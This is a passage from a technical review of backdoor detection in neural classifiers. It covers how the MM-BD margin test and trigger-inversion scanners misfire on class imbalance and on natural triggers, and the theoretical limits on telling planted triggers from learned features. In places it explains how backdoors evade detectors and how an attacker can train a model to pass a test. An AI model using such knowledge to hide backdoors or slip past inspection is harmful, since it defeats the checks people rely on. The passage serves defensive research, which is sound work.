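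Class imbalance can also make a network unable to tell rare classes apart. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and Menon and colleagues note that these vectors may be shorter for rare classes. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) studies a simplified network in which training can set the features of each picture freely. Beyond a certain imbalance, the vectors of all the rare classes in this network become identical, so it gives these classes equal probabilities for every input. This effect is known as minority collapse.

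This would strongly affect the margin test. If two classes have identical logits, neither logit can exceed the other, so neither class can have a margin above zero. "Truck" would then stand out even if its own margin were ordinary.

Whether the collapse is ever complete depends on the model studied. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) finds that the angle between rare classes shrinks steadily as the imbalance grows but reaches zero only in the limit. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives an exact threshold for complete collapse, which depends on the number of samples and on training settings such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. Even partial collapse matters here, because the null distribution comes from the margins of the other classes.

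### Too little variety

A class can also stand out because its training pictures are too similar. At each training step, every picture pushes the weights of its class in the direction of the picture's features, by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives the correct label. A thousand identical pictures move the weights 1,000 times as far as one picture, while a thousand unrelated pictures move them only about 32 times as far because they push in different directions. The same repetition strengthens a trigger, which is how a few hundred poisoned pictures can have such a strong effect.

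But the push fades once the network classifies the repeated picture with high confidence. For a linear model, in the limit of long training, a thousand copies of one picture give the same weights as a single copy. Repetition explains why a network learns a constant feature quickly, but not why that feature would keep its lead after very long training.

A trigger also has to outweigh the other features of the image it is added to, such as those of a frog mislabeled as a truck. The images in a class of nearly identical red trucks contain no such conflict, so low variety reproduces only part of what poisoning does. Low variety is more likely to cause a false detection when the repeated feature also separates the class from a very similar one, as stripes separate zebras from horses.

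### Experiments with imbalanced data

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance on MM-BD. They trained clean CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 pictures of each class except "truck", and increased the number of truck pictures from one classifier to the next. MM-BD worked under moderate imbalance but made false detections when the imbalance was severe.

The "severe" imbalance can't have exceeded 5 to 1 between trucks and any other class, because CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures of trucks. The log-frequency shift is therefore at most 1.6, which could cause an alarm only if the other margins were small or very close together. The false detections suggest that imbalance also affected the weights.

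The team trained the classifiers with both ordinary and reweighted sampling, which shows the network images from rare classes more often to balance the data. They describe reweighting as common practice, but their conclusion about moderate and severe imbalance does not distinguish between the two methods. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that reweighting solves the problem. Mor and Carmon explain that it has little effect on a model that can fit all its training data, because it does not change which classifier training eventually converges to. A false detection is therefore still possible when a publisher says they reweighted the data.

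*MM-BD* provides some less controlled evidence from GTSRB, a dataset with 43 classes of German traffic signs, some much more common than others. Its test flagged 3 of 30 clean classifiers trained on GTSRB, and none of the 40 trained on two balanced datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that imbalance may have caused the false detections, but they also cite GTSRB as evidence that the test still works under moderate imbalance. With so few false detections, either reading is possible. The datasets also differ in their images and network architectures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of imbalance.

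Class imbalance had no effect in a study of spiking neural networks, whose neurons send on-off pulses instead of continuous values. Each neuron builds up an internal charge, its membrane potential, before it fires. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* adapts the maximum margin test by using the average membrane potential in place of the logit. The experiment used clean models trained to recognise hand gestures, with 90 recordings of each class except one and a gradually increasing number of that class. The detection result did not change as the imbalance grew.

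They present this as an improvement on MM-BD, but the two results may not conflict. Because they consider it impractical for one class to have more than twice as many samples as the others, their experiment is probably weak evidence about the larger imbalances that caused trouble for MM-BD. At 2 to 1, the log-frequency shift is only 0.7. Unlike ordinary logits, which have no upper limit, the membrane potential also can't exceed the level at which the neuron fires, and this may keep a common class from building up an extreme margin.

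### The size of the anomaly does not reveal its cause

Poisoning itself makes the training set slightly imbalanced, since the doctored pictures all carry the target label, but this imbalance is too small to explain the large margins of backdoored classifiers. The largest CIFAR-10 attacks in *MM-BD* added 2,000 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000, which gives a ratio of 1.4 to 1 and a log-frequency shift of 0.3.

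Wang and colleagues also tested whether class imbalance could explain the large margins. They poisoned a training set that had exactly 4,000 pictures with each label, and MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. The experiment covers only one attack, but it shows that a backdoor can produce a very large margin without class imbalance.

A classifier without a backdoor can also produce such a tiny p-value, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a classifier on clean data and added a term to the loss that rewarded a large maximum margin for "truck". The classifier got 91.42% of the test pictures right, about the same as ordinary clean models. MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, more than 20,000 times smaller than that of the backdoored classifier.

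The experiment shows that a network can have a large margin without poisoned data and without losing accuracy. It doesn't show how often clean models have such margins because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an honest developer would have no reason to train a classifier this way. If the null distribution is right, a small p-value makes it unlikely that the margin is a chance result, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a trigger, an imbalanced dataset or an unusual loss.

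### Two ways to limit the margins

Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of the repair that limits the signals inside the network, one for backdoors and one for non-malicious overfitting. Neither changes the network's weights. The program searches for inputs with large margins, lowers the limits to shrink those margins, and repeats. It needs a small, balanced set of clean images, 50 per class for CIFAR-10, to preserve the network's accuracy.

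Maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC), the version for backdoors, penalises any change in the network's logits on these clean pictures. Maximum-margin overfitting mitigation (MMOM) instead minimises the cross-entropy against their correct labels, which allows the logits to change.

MMAC lowered the attack success rate of a noise patch from 99.4% to 2.2%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.6% to 88.4%. It worked about as well on four of the five other attacks in the study, but the chessboard pattern still succeeded 26% of the time.

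On imbalanced data, preserving the logits also preserves the error in them. The table shows the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 classifiers on a balanced test set. In the long-tailed datasets, the number of images falls by a constant factor from each class to the next. In the stepped datasets, five classes are common and five are rare.

| Training data | No repair | MMAC | MMOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail, 100 to 1 | 73.36% | 72.63% | 80.98% |
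| Long tail, 10 to 1 | 87.80% | 87.78% | 88.43% |
| Steps, 100 to 1 | 67.86% | 67.62% | 77.37% |
| Steps, 10 to 1 | 86.12% | 86.13% | 88.21% |

MMOM helped most where the imbalance was greatest, while MMAC never made a noticeable improvement. MMOM also barely lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, from 93.20% to 93.08%. But on CIFAR-100 with only five training images for each rare class, it lowered accuracy from 39.18% to 37.08%. The original network had learned almost nothing about those classes, and limiting its signals could not supply the missing features.

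Another test in the paper weakens the case that the large margins caused the poor accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran MMOM without its margin penalty on the 100 to 1 long-tailed classifier, so that it only fitted the limits to the labelled pictures. Accuracy still rose from 73.4% to 80.1%, compared with 80.8% for the best setting with the penalty. The penalty improved accuracy on the rarest class and reduced it on the most common one, but most of the overall gain came from the 500 balanced pictures and their labels.

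In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested overtraining by training a classifier on the 100 to 1 long-tailed data for 1,000 passes instead of the usual 200. Overall accuracy rose from 73.43% to 75.14%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell while the common classes improved, so the longer training amplified the imbalance. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.84%, higher than its result after 200 passes.

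This result fits the theory that longer training favours common classes, but it does not show the effect of overtraining alone, because the data were imbalanced from the start. The experiment also measures accuracy rather than detection. Overtraining on balanced data could plausibly cause false detections, but neither this paper nor *MM-BD* reports how often a detector flags clean classifiers trained this way.

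### Accuracy as a clue

A loss of accuracy suggests overfitting rather than a backdoor. Class imbalance lowers accuracy mainly on the rare classes, because the classifier often mistakes their images for those of common classes. But in the main CIFAR-10 attacks in *MM-BD*, even average accuracy hardly changed, at between 91.1% and 91.8%, compared with 91.6% for clean classifiers.

An inspector can therefore measure the accuracy for each class and note which wrong answers are most common. If the flagged class is "truck", and the classifier recognises nearly all trucks but also mistakes many cars and ships for trucks, imbalance is a good explanation for the flag. If accuracy is about the same for all classes, severe imbalance is unlikely.

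The test set must be balanced for this to work. A classifier might recognise 97% of trucks but only 60% of the pictures in each of the other classes. It would score 94% on a test set with 100 trucks for every picture from each other class, but only 64% on a balanced set. A publisher who took the test pictures from the same source as the training data could report the higher figure in good faith.

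The inspector also needs enough pictures per class. With ten, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only a large difference between classes would be clear. With 50, the standard error is about 4 points. Some classes are harder than others even when the data are balanced, so a modest difference may mean nothing.

A loss of a few points of accuracy is weak evidence for either class imbalance or a backdoor, because imbalance and some backdoors both lower accuracy. The long-tailed classifier with a 10 to 1 imbalance scored about 5 points less than one trained on balanced data, partly because it had fewer training pictures. In the 2023 paper, classifiers with a clean-label backdoor averaged 88.7%, compared with 91.4% for clean ones. Normal accuracy doesn't prove a backdoor either, since the clean classifier with the artificially enlarged margin also had normal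 accuracy.

The hardest case is a classifier trained on data that is both imbalanced and poisoned. Suppose trucks are by far the most common class and an attacker has also planted a backdoor to "truck". The classifier does badly on rare classes and often predicts "truck" by mistake, just as it would without the backdoor. Poor accuracy on rare classes is evidence of imbalance but does not rule out poisoning, so an inspector who accepts imbalance as the whole explanation will miss the attack.

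If the backdoor targets a rare class such as "frog", the accuracy check is more helpful. Imbalance should not enlarge the margin of a rare class, so a flag on "frog" needs another explanation. But a large margin in another class can keep MM-BD from flagging "frog". Suppose eight classes have maximum margins that average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, "truck" has 18 because of imbalance, and "frog" has 19 because of the backdoor. MM-BD sets aside only "frog" and includes "truck" in the null distribution. This raises the limit from about 15.8 to about 20.5, which is above the margin for "frog", so the backdoor goes undetected.

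## Natural features that behave like triggers

Even an accurate classifier trained on balanced data can respond to patterns that work like triggers. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) searched for a patch that would make a clean, publicly available classifier for ImageNet photographs mistake hummingbirds for juncos, which are small North American sparrows. They found one, 25 pixels square, that resembles a junco's eyes and beak. With this patch in the top-left corner, the classifier labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

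A junco's face in the corner of a hummingbird photo can make a classifier label the photo "junco" even if nobody planted a backdoor. The classifier has correctly learned that a junco's face is evidence of a junco. But most image classifiers detect a feature in the same way all over the picture, so a face in the corner can count almost as much as a face on a bird. Clean training data rarely contain a hummingbird with a junco's face in the corner, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

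Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that fits such cases. A natural backdoor exists in an accurate model if nobody tampered with its data or training, and one and the same change $T$ has two effects on most pictures $x$ of a source class:

$$f(T(x)) = t \quad\text{and}\quad h(T(x)) = h(x).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $t$ is the target class and $h$ is a person's judgement of what the picture shows. Nobody can write a formula for $h$, so in practice Tao and colleagues limit how much $T$ may change the picture. Whether such a response should be called a "backdoor" is a separate question.

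If a trigger could be any size, every classifier would have natural backdoors. Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier will very likely label any picture "junco" if a junco photograph replaces 80% of it. The problem for detectors is that some clean classifiers also respond to patterns as small as a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22×22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, that made a clean ImageNet classifier put 93.8% of 50,000 pictures into one class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture. A detector that recovered both patches exactly and treated smaller patches as more suspicious would rate the clean classifier as more likely to have a backdoor.

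### Classes with and without a lookalike

A class can mislead a detector because it closely resembles another class or because it resembles none. The TrojAI programme, which tested detectors on hundreds of clean and backdoored models in each round, includes an example of close resemblance. In round 2, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs. One clean model, number 123, had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre.

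Liu and colleagues scanned this model with ABS, which examines a network's neurons for signs of a likely target class, then searches for a patch that makes the network assign pictures to that class. ABS found a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol and made the model classify the first octagonal sign as the second. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored because the patch was about as small as the planted triggers they are designed to find.

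A class with no lookalike is more of a problem for a margin test because it can stand out among classes that have one, such as TinyImageNet's "plunger" and "drumstick".

A made-up classifier can show both effects at once. It sorts signs into three classes, and each class's logit is the number of its parts visible in the picture. Octagon A consists of two pieces of octagonal outline and symbol A. Octagon B has the same outline but symbol B, and the triangle has three parts of its own.

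| | Octagon A | Octagon B | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fewest changed parts that turn another sign into this one | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A complete octagon A scores 3 for its own class and 2 for octagon B, giving a margin of 1, the largest that any combination of parts can produce for that class. A complete triangle scores 3 for its own class and 0 for either octagon, giving a margin of 3. Turning one octagon into the other takes two changes, because only the symbol has to be swapped, while turning an octagon into a triangle takes at least four. A detector that searches for small triggers would therefore flag the octagons, while one that searches for large margins would flag the triangle.

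By contrast, a class targeted by a planted trigger tends to have both a small trigger and a large margin. If both kinds of detector flag the same class, a natural lookalike is a less likely explanation.

The made-up classifier probably exaggerates the problem for MM-BD. MM-BD maximises the margin directly, and it raised no false alarms on the clean TinyImageNet classifiers of Wang and colleagues. This may be because a search over free pixel values can fill the picture with copies of a distinguishing symbol, so even a class with a lookalike can reach a large margin. The made-up classifier, by contrast, counts each part only once.

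Classes that look alike mislead trigger inversion mainly when the detector examines one pair of classes at a time. A patch that turned every sign into octagon B would also have to work on triangles, so it would be larger. But a detector that doesn't examine pairs may miss attacks with a single source class. The round 2 models had 5 to 25 classes, or 20 to 600 ordered pairs, and one pair that looks alike can be enough for a false detection.

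A natural trigger also doesn't have to look like a feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues show a clean model with two classes of sign in which even the symbols look alike. In that model, ABS found a small patch that didn't obviously resemble either sign, presumably because almost any disturbance was enough to switch the classifier from one class to the other.

### How many clean TrojAI models looked backdoored

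Round 2 had 552 clean models and 552 backdoored ones. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. As a result, most teams' detectors produced many false detections.

A stricter limit on trigger size would prevent some of these false detections, but it would also make a detector miss attacks. Half of the backdoored models in round 2 had a coloured polygon as their trigger, with an area of 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues searched with ABS for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a limit of 900 pixels, it flagged 218 clean models and found 254 of the 276 polygon backdoors.

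The other backdoored models responded to a photo filter, so ABS also searched for filters. The table shows the false detections from both searches in three rounds of the competition.

| Round | Clean models | Largest patch allowed | Flagged in patch search | Flagged in filter search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 552 | 900 pixels | 218 (39%) | 293 (53%) |
| 3 | 504 | 1,600 pixels | 208 (41%) | 334 (66%) |
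| 4 | 504 | 1,200 pixels | 355 (70%) | 376 (75%) |

After round 2, the organisers tried to suppress natural triggers with adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to fool it. This seems to have helped with patches, since ABS flagged about the same share of clean models in round 3 as before, even though its patches could be almost twice as large.

Round 4 had a different problem because the organisers supplied only 2 to 5 clean pictures, down from 10 to 20. With so few, a search can easily find a patch that fools the classifier on all of them but would fail on others. Such a patch isn't a natural backdoor, and an inspector could rule it out by testing it on fresh pictures.

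Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that Neural Cleanse flags fewer clean classifiers when it is given more pictures. Wang and colleagues gave it ten pictures per class, and it flagged 13 of 30 clean classifiers. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, gave it the full training set, and it flagged none of 50. The two teams also trained their classifiers differently, so the number of pictures may not explain the whole difference.

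The TrojAI rates may be unusually high because the artificial signs often shared a shape and a colour. But searching for large triggers also causes false detections in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. When Liu and colleagues let ABS change up to 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, it flagged 17 of 20 clean classifiers. One of the triggers it found for "deer" resembled antlers. When they raised the limit to 600 pixels, it flagged all 20.

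### Searching for natural versions of known attacks

Tao and colleagues looked for natural backdoors much more widely. They collected 20 published attacks and asked whether clean models already responded to the same kinds of triggers. They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models that classify text, and 2 models that analyse computer programs.

For image classifiers, they grouped the attacks by what the attacker keeps small: the number of changed pixels, the overall change in pixel values, the largest change to any pixel, or the change in more abstract features such as style. For each group, they built a search that adjusts a trigger until the model assigns the altered images to the target class, with a steep penalty as the change approaches the limit. They counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

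The table gives results for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using triggers meant to work on every class. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes and report the highest success rate for each model. The figures are averages of these highest rates.

| Kind of trigger | Change to the picture | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Half of it comes from a picture of another class | 99.95% |
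| Invisible | A faint pattern that encodes a string of text | 95.5% |
| DFST | The colours of a sunrise | 89.8% |
| Patch | The same small patch each time | 88.3% |
| Blend | A faint picture or noise over the whole image | 86.4% |
| Dynamic | A patch that varies in place and pattern | 83.6% |
| Reflection | A simulated reflection in glass | 79.7% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Filter | A photo filter | 68.0% |
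| Input-aware | A few pixels, chosen separately for each picture | 57.7% |
| WaNet | A slight warping of lines | 31.5% |

Only the warping attack lacked a convincing natural version. Tao and colleagues suggest that such precise distortions of lines don't occur in the real world, so a network trained on clean data wouldn't learn to respond to them. If so, a strong response to warping would be better evidence of an attack than a strong response to a patch.

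Adding a few words was enough to make the text models misclassify their input. For example, adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made one model classify about 90% of them as negative. Altogether, the searches found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Among existing scanners, Neural Cleanse found 24 in the same models, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65.

The total of 315 depends on how many target classes and kinds of trigger the researchers tried, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable a typical model is. Some of the triggers also change the picture so much that the target label is arguably correct, such as "airplane" for a picture that is half airplane and half car. The small patches are more troubling because a person would still easily recognise the original object.

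A natural backdoor doesn't necessarily cause a false detection. Neural Cleanse flags a class only if the trigger it reconstructs for that class is much smaller than those for the other classes. In the clean CIFAR-10 classifiers of Xu and colleagues, the reconstructed patches were equivalent to about 52 fully replaced pixels on average, compared with about 9 in classifiers with a planted 2×2 trigger. If every class has a natural trigger of around 50 pixels, none is much smaller than the rest, and Neural Cleanse correctly flags none of them.

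Natural features can also hide a planted backdoor. Xu and colleagues note that a search for the trigger may instead find a distinctive feature of the target class, such as the wings of an airplane. That feature is usually larger than the trigger, so the class no longer looks unusual. They believe this is why Neural Cleanse missed 7 of their 100 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. However, they give only one example and do not count how many of the misses this explains.

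### Where natural triggers come from

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They took eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures and searched for triggers that fooled three of them at once. Some triggers had to get any picture classified as a cat, while others had to do this only for pictures of dogs. Most of the triggers also fooled the other five classifiers on more than 70% of pictures, and the weaker ones worked on about half, compared with 10% for random guessing.

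All eight models were trained on the same pictures, so a weakness they share plausibly comes from those pictures. The argument is indirect, because the experiment compares different models without changing the data. Architecture also matters somewhat, since most triggers worked better on networks from the same family as their source networks.

Training settings had less influence. Tao and colleagues retrained one network several times, changing one setting each time, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Using smaller batches, with fewer pictures per training step, lowered the triggers' success rate by about 20 percentage points. But the triggers still worked on roughly half of the pictures or more.

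Adversarial training reduced the problem but made classifiers much less accurate. With the strongest version tested on ImageNet classifiers, the search needed a patch larger than the limit, so the patch no longer counted as a natural backdoor. Accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained model. Weaker versions still allowed patches that worked on more than 70% of pictures.

Natural triggers between similar classes may be unavoidable, because the classifier has to rely on whatever small feature separates them. They are harder to justify between classes that look nothing alike, where Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contain some feature too often in one class. If most truck photographs carried the same photographer's watermark, for example, a network could learn to treat the watermark as evidence of a truck. Pasting the watermark onto a photograph of a frog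 would then produce much the same response as a planted trigger, although nobody had intended it.

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces Cognitive Distillation, a method for looking for such shortcuts. It covers as much of a picture as possible with random noise while keeping the model's output almost the same. The uncovered part is what the model needs for its answer.

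In an example from a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, Huang and colleagues found that a large area of the main object remained in a clean picture, while surprisingly little remained in pictures with triggers. Eight of the eleven attacks they studied spread the trigger over the whole picture, but even then only faint, scattered pixels remained. The researchers conclude that the link between a trigger and its label is much simpler than the link between a real object and its label.

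A biased dataset can also contain a very simple link between a feature and a label. Huang and colleagues therefore propose using the same measurement to find possible biases in face datasets such as CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as hair colour and glasses. If nearly all the blond people in a training set were women, a classifier meant to recognise women could rely on hair colour alone. Changing a man's hair to blond would then change the classifier's answer. A small remaining area shows that the model depends on a simple cue, but it doesn't show whether an attacker or a careless data collector put the cue there.

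### Biased words in code models

Language models that work with computer code allow a more direct test of dataset bias, because a researcher can remove one word from a trigger and see the effect. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for natural triggers in five such models, covering 44 combinations of model, task and target. The tasks were detecting defects, finding code that matches a description, summarising code and repairing it.

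The triggers were new names for variables or functions, which normally don't affect what a program does. In one case, the model CodeBERT correctly classified a piece of code as defective, but classified it as free of defects after Chen and colleagues renamed a variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice".

Most of the triggers rarely produced the target answer. Their success rates, measured for 38 of the 44 combinations, ranged from 1% to 74%, and 30 were below 10%. Planted triggers in the defect detectors, by comparison, succeeded almost every time. A name that works on 1% of inputs hardly fits a definition that requires most inputs to change class, so the claim that natural backdoors are prevalent in these models depends on using the term loosely.

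The strongest natural triggers affected defect detection, which has only two possible answers. The three detectors were right only 60% to 66% of the time, which suggests that many of their answers were uncertain and easy to change. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the least accurate detector's answers were the hardest to change. The study's two "large" models have only about a billion parameters each, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in use today.

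Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the training code was associated with a target. They called a word biased if its association was more than three standard deviations above the average. Every CodeBERT trigger they list for code search and summarisation contains at least one biased word. For example, the code search trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", whose target was searches containing the word "file", moved code to an average position 31% of the way down the list of results. With "filename" removed from the trigger, the average position was 41%. Removing unbiased words usually made little difference.

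This is better evidence of a cause than the transfer between image classifiers, because it identifies which part of the trigger matters. But biased words alone were not enough. When Chen and colleagues made a trigger from the five most biased words, it worked only slightly better than five random words.

"Bias" may also not be the right word for all of these associations. The trigger that changed "read" to "write" in summaries contains the word "Write" three times. A function with "write" in its name usually does write something, so the word is a useful clue. The mistake occurs because someone gave the function a misleading name, which might confuse a human programmer too.

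### Point clouds and the margin test

Most of this evidence concerns detectors that search for triggers, and there is less on how natural backdoors affect MM-BD. The most relevant results come from classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points in space, such as those a laser scanner records from nearby surfaces. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small cluster of points to the training examples. In a street scene, the cluster might look like a ball that a pedestrian is carrying.

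Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on ten clean and ten backdoored point-cloud classifiers. It correctly identified eight of the clean ones and seven of the backdoored ones. The planted triggers succeeded 99% of the time on average, so weak attacks don't explain the missed backdoors. MM-BD also correctly identified all ten clean and all ten backdoored classifiers of spoken commands.

The team suggests that natural backdoors may cause both kinds of error. Earlier research had found that even clean point-cloud classifiers respond to a common pattern of added points. A class with a strong natural trigger could stand out in a clean model and mask the real target in a backdoored one.

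Wang and colleagues did not check whether the two clean models that MM-BD flagged had stronger natural triggers than the eight it cleared. The sample is also too small to show that false detections are unusually common for point-cloud classifiers. MM-BD flagged 2 of 10 clean point-cloud models and 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, and 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%.

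## Whether a planted backdoor differs in kind from a learned feature

Clean classifiers can respond to small patterns much as backdoored ones do, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Whether a planted backdoor differs in kind from a learned feature depends on how "backdoor" is defined. It can be defined by its history, as a response to a trigger that someone planted; by its function, as any response in which a small pattern overrides the rest of the image; or by its departure from real data, as a response to a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but not outside it.

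### Three definitions and three test cases

An attacker who wanted a classifier to mistake malignant skin lesions for benign ones could put a coloured sticker in many of the benign training photographs. One widely used public collection has the same pattern by accident. According to *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), 8,973 of the collection's 19,298 benign pictures contain coloured calibration patches, and none of its 2,506 malignant pictures do.

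Nauta and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on this collection and then pasted patches into malignant test images. The patches changed the classifier's prediction to benign for 69.5% of the lesions it had correctly classified as malignant. Filling the same area with artificial skin had little effect, so the patch itself was responsible.

A beak that really identifies a species, such as the junco's, which worked as a trigger in *EX-RAY*, is a different case. The table applies each definition to the three cases.

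| Definition of a backdoor | Sticker added by an attacker | Same sticker present by accident | Beak that marks a species |
|---|---|---|---|
| History: someone planted it | Yes | No | No |
| Function: a small pattern overrides other evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Departure: the link fails outside the training data | Yes | Yes | No |

Defining a backdoor by its history fits ordinary language, and an accusation of sabotage requires that definition. But the history may leave no trace in the model. If an attacker and a careless clinic put the same stickers in the same pictures, the two training sets are identical, and the same training produces identical networks. An inspector would need evidence from outside the model, such as records of who collected the data.

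An inspector can apply the definition by function to a finished model by searching for a pattern and measuring how often it works. Tao and colleagues deliberately leave origin out of their definition. A drawback is that the beak counts as a backdoor even though the classifier has learned something true about juncos.

The definition by departure separates the beak from the stickers. It draws on the idea of a spurious correlation, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe as a non-causal link in the training data that changes in the test data. A reliable feature $\Phi(X)$ of a picture $X$ predicts the label $Y$ equally well in any two environments, such as two clinics:

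$$P(Y\mid \Phi(X), E=e_1) = P(Y\mid \Phi(X), E=e_2).$$

In the public skin collection, every lesion with a patch is benign. A clinic that puts patches beside all its lesions would break this link, but a junco's beak is part of the bird in any collection. Chen and colleagues similarly explain the natural backdoors in their code models as shortcuts learned from clean but biased data.

This definition depends on which environments count. If clinics everywhere used patches only beside harmless lesions, the patch would be as reliable as the beak. Real data also can't show how a classifier should label a hummingbird photograph with a junco's beak in the corner, because such pictures don't occur.

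Another result from Nauta and colleagues is hard to classify. They replaced the patches in the training pictures with artificial skin and retrained the classifier. Inserting patches still changed its prediction to benign for 33.5% of the malignant lesions it had classified correctly, so biased training data explain only part of the original effect. The researchers suspect that the network responds unpredictably to patches because it has never seen any.

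### Why the same data can come from an attack or from nature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell planted triggers from natural features without assumptions. The defender it considers has the whole training set, which is more than a post-training inspector has.

Khaddaj and colleagues begin by treating a trigger as a feature, which they define as any function that returns yes or no for each picture. "Contains a beak" is one such function, and "contains the attacker's patch" is another.

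An attacker can choose a feature that might have occurred naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, but better editing could fix that. An attacker may not even need to edit pictures. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that everyday objects already in public photographs can serve as triggers once the attacker changes the labels.

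Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", even when no one has altered the training data. An attacker can use this natural response just as they would use a planted one.

The last premise is that nobody has a mathematical description of natural image data. Classical methods for finding tampered data assume that clean data follow a known kind of distribution and treat examples that don't fit as suspicious. Without such a description for images, a defender has no basis for calling a group of cats in hats tampered rather than unusual. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors without assumptions is ill-defined.

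Bayes' theorem shows how far this conclusion reaches. For a training set $S$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S)}{P(\text{nature}\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid \text{attack})}{P(S\mid \text{nature})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{nature})}.$$

A defender who assumes nothing about natural data can't calculate $P(S\mid\text{nature})$, and so can't calculate the odds, but this doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. Suppose 500 pictures of frogs, ships and cats all contain the same patch of noise and are labelled "truck". To conclude that the patch was probably planted, the defender need only assume that honest collectors rarely repeat the same noise pixel for pixel. Cats wearing hats are a harder case because no equally safe assumption rules out a natural origin.

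Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than a proof. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They give the detector the training set and complete knowledge of how clean examples are distributed, and assume only that the attacker's examples follow a clearly different distribution. To keep its error rate at 10% against every such attack, a detector would need at least $10^{3697}$ training images in the CIFAR-10 format, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000.

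An extreme case shows why the number is so large. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a vast number of possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secret one-thousandth of them. Any of the attacker's examples could also have been a clean one, so the only clue is that examples repeat too often. Repeats remain extremely rare until the training set's size approaches the square root of the number of possibilities.

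Real photographs are not spread out like this, and the theorem concerns the worst case. Pichler and colleagues accept that a detector can work in specific situations if it relies on assumptions about the data or the attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and other cryptographic results show that some planted backdoors are undetectable to any inspector examining the network's weights.

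Every practical detector therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. The assumption may be that the trigger is small, or that poisoned pictures look different from clean ones inside the network. For MM-BD, it is that a trigger widens the margin more than natural features do. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained a backdoored model to pass their own test.

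Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make an assumption about the attacker instead of the data. They study functions that output 0 or 1, and they choose the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. Otherwise, either the original or the backdoored function could pass as the original. For example, suppose every function outputs 1 for exactly one input. An inspector who finds that input can't tell whether an attacker caused the output, since an original function also outputs 1 for one input.

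If the trigger is chosen at random, a defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always tell whether a given input is the trigger, provided the share of answers the backdoor changes is far below $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of possible classifiers can label in every possible way. However, this defender judges one suspicious input, while a post-training inspector has to judge a model without seeing any triggered input.

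### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more training picture that contains it greatly changes how the network handles other pictures that contain it.

To measure this, they train many networks on random parts of the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin of the labelled class on pictures with feature $\phi$, when the training data contain exactly $k$ other pictures with that feature. The strength of the feature is

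$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

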